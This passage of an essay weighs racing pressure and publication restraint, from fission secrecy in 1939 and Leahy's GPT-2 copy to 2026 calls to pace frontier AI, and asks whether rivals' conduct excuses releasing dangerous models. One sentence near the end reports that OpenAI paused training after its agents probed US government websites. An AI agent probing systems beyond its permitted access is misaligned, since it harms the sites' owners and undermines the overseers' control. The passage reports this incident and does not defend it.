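In a 2023 essay for TIME, Katja Grace of AI Impacts described races like the one in the right-hand column. She argued that the usual comparison with an arms race is misleading because the winner of a race to build superhuman AI might be the AI itself, so rushing could be a losing move even for the company that finishes first. She compared the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person considers sprinting because someone else might sprint less carefully. She wrote that the kind of race depends partly on how much safer a slower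 pace would be, how bad it is to come second and how much danger each extra runner adds.

Grace's argument works best for disasters that would also hit whoever caused them. A company may lose very little itself if its published model helps criminals attack a hospital, which moves it back towards the left-hand column even though the harm to everyone else is the same. Grace recognised this gap between a company's interests and society's, and warned that talk of an arms race suits researchers and investors who want fame and money. A government could narrow the gap by making releasers pay for more of the damage.

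### Physicists asked to keep quiet

Nuclear physicists faced this problem in 1939, soon after the discovery that a uranium atom can split. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, a bomb might be possible. According to Bostrom and colleagues, Joseph Rotblat noticed early that year that splitting uranium released extra neutrons. He correctly assumed that others were doing similar experiments, but he told nobody until war broke out and his fear of a German bomb outweighed his caution.

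The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade other physicists not to publish their research on nuclear fission. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group was doing similar work, and warned him that publication might help certain governments build bombs. The French group published its first results in March anyway. When Szilard's colleagues repeated the request, Joliot-Curie cabled that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, since the American press had already heard about related work. His group published its estimate of the number of neutrons released per fission in April. Within days, German physicists wrote to their government about the possible uses of fission.

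Joliot-Curie had pointed to other people's disclosures, and he was right that others were close behind. But Szilard and Enrico Fermi, the people most willing to wait, had been holding back their own results in New York, and they gave up waiting because the French had published.

A second attempt to withhold fission research went better. In 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit arranged for American journals to send papers on fission to a committee, which could ask authors to postpone publication. The United States wasn't yet at war, and the scheme was voluntary. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper suggesting that common uranium could be turned into a new bomb material, and it appeared only in 1946. Fermi's group also withheld measurements showing that pure graphite could help sustain a chain reaction. German researchers tested impure graphite, concluded that graphite wouldn't work and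 relied on scarce heavy water instead, though historians disagree about how much this slowed them.

Over the year, Hitler's advance had made the danger harder to dismiss. A few editors controlled what appeared in print. Journals could also record the date a paper was submitted, so physicists no longer had to fear that a rival would get the credit. These conditions, rather than greater virtue, gave each physicist less to lose by waiting and more reason to believe that the others would wait too.

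Their restraint still alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why and wrote to Stalin. The secrecy also served a project to build the bomb, so it delayed the spread of the knowledge but did not prevent its use.

### A student with a copy of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that writes text, but held back the largest version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive writing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built his own copy and announced in June that he would publish it. One of his reasons was that others could build one too, so withholding his would protect nobody.

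He changed his mind within days, after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. In his essay "The Hacker Learns to Trust", he explained that he still didn't think GPT-2 was very dangerous. But he argued that a laboratory might one day build something that was, and that its staff would find it harder to withhold it if they expected an outsider to publish a copy straight away. He decided that helping to establish a habit of caution was worth more than releasing this model.

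Leahy's original prediction proved correct. Two researchers from Brown University published a copy that August, and OpenAI released the original in November. His restraint delayed the release of a copy by less than two months, and it probably prevented no harm, since his copy didn't perform as well as OpenAI's model. He had also hoped for the kind of side effects Glover describes, in which one person's refusal makes the next one easier. Those effects are hard to measure, and even Leahy didn't hold back for long. In 2020 he helped found EleutherAI, which later published the weights of increasingly large language models.

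### Calls to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, 1,324 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", asking for help to slow down jointly. According to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They were worried that intense competition would combine with AI systems that speed up AI research.

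OpenAI also signed the letter in favour of open weights published four days earlier, as did NVIDIA. Willison says Microsoft coordinated that letter. The two letters are compatible, because one is about how fast companies build new models and the other is about who may download them. But if the closed leaders slowed down, open-weight developers would probably slow down too, since they have followed some months behind.

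The employees asked for tools rather than an immediate halt, which makes sense in an assurance game. In such a game, a lab is willing to wait if its rivals do, but it needs a way to check that they are waiting.

Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate on their pace and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to do the same. This is a promising way to build trust because the first company to act loses little if nobody follows, and the evaluators could later help verify a bigger agreement. But evaluators alone don't slow AI development, and the steps that would slow it still depend on other companies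 and governments.

Some of those others have been unwilling. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security. President Trump said the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, unenforceable in court, on internal controls and outside auditors. The United States and China had agreed a few days earlier to hold talks about advanced AI, but neither agreement covers the pace of development.

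One company did stop for a while without such an agreement. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. The pause counts against the claim that competition leaves a leading company no choice. It isn't evidence that companies will wait for each other, because it followed OpenAI's own failures.

### Whether the excuse creates a duty

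If a company says its rivals left it no choice, it seems fair to ask what it has done to change that. Wisor would require people who act to preempt someone worse to also work for rules that spare others the same choice. The same reasoning applies when the rivals are no worse. A factory owner might say he has to dump waste in the river because his competitors do. If he then lobbies against a ban on dumping, he isn't trapped by the competition, because he is helping to maintain it.

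If a developer says it would rather nobody published dangerous models, and means it, it should welcome an agreement that binds everyone, itself included. A developer that opposes any such agreement may still have good reasons, such as a fear that governments would abuse the control it gave them. But then it publishes because it thinks publishing is good, and it should defend the release on those grounds without mentioning inevitability.

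The main objection is that a student or a small company can't secure a treaty with China, and nobody can have a duty to do what they can't. Requiring them to campaign for one anyway would only produce empty gestures. Powerful companies might even prefer gestures, since they can publicly support an agreement so demanding that they expect nobody to sign it, and carry on as before.

This is right about people with no influence, but most of those who plead inevitability about powerful AI models have some. Few companies can train such models, and each can influence the others. Even a modest chance of persuading a rival to hold back can be worth a lot. In the earlier invented example of a company and one rival, publication leads to 500 units of harm over five years, and joint restraint leads to none. If the company has even a 5% chance of getting the rival to hold back with it, trying prevents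 25 units of harm on average.

The duty also doesn't have to be a duty to succeed. A company can promise to withhold a certain kind of model for as long as named rivals do, say how it will judge whether they are doing so, and let outsiders check its own conduct. This is almost the reverse of a safety rule that loosens when a rival goes ahead, because the company announces in advance that it will match restraint. If the rivals refuse, the company loses almost nothing by having made the promise, so a lack of power is a poor reason not to make it. Such a promise might have been useful in October 2026, when several Chinese developers began to hold back weights or reduce their models' hacking abilities.

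People who can't influence their rivals can still choose what they say about them. In the vaccine markets, traders became more active when they heard that others were active. Someone who says publicly that a release is certain, when the evidence supports only a 60% chance, may therefore be making it more likely. They should at least give an honest estimate.
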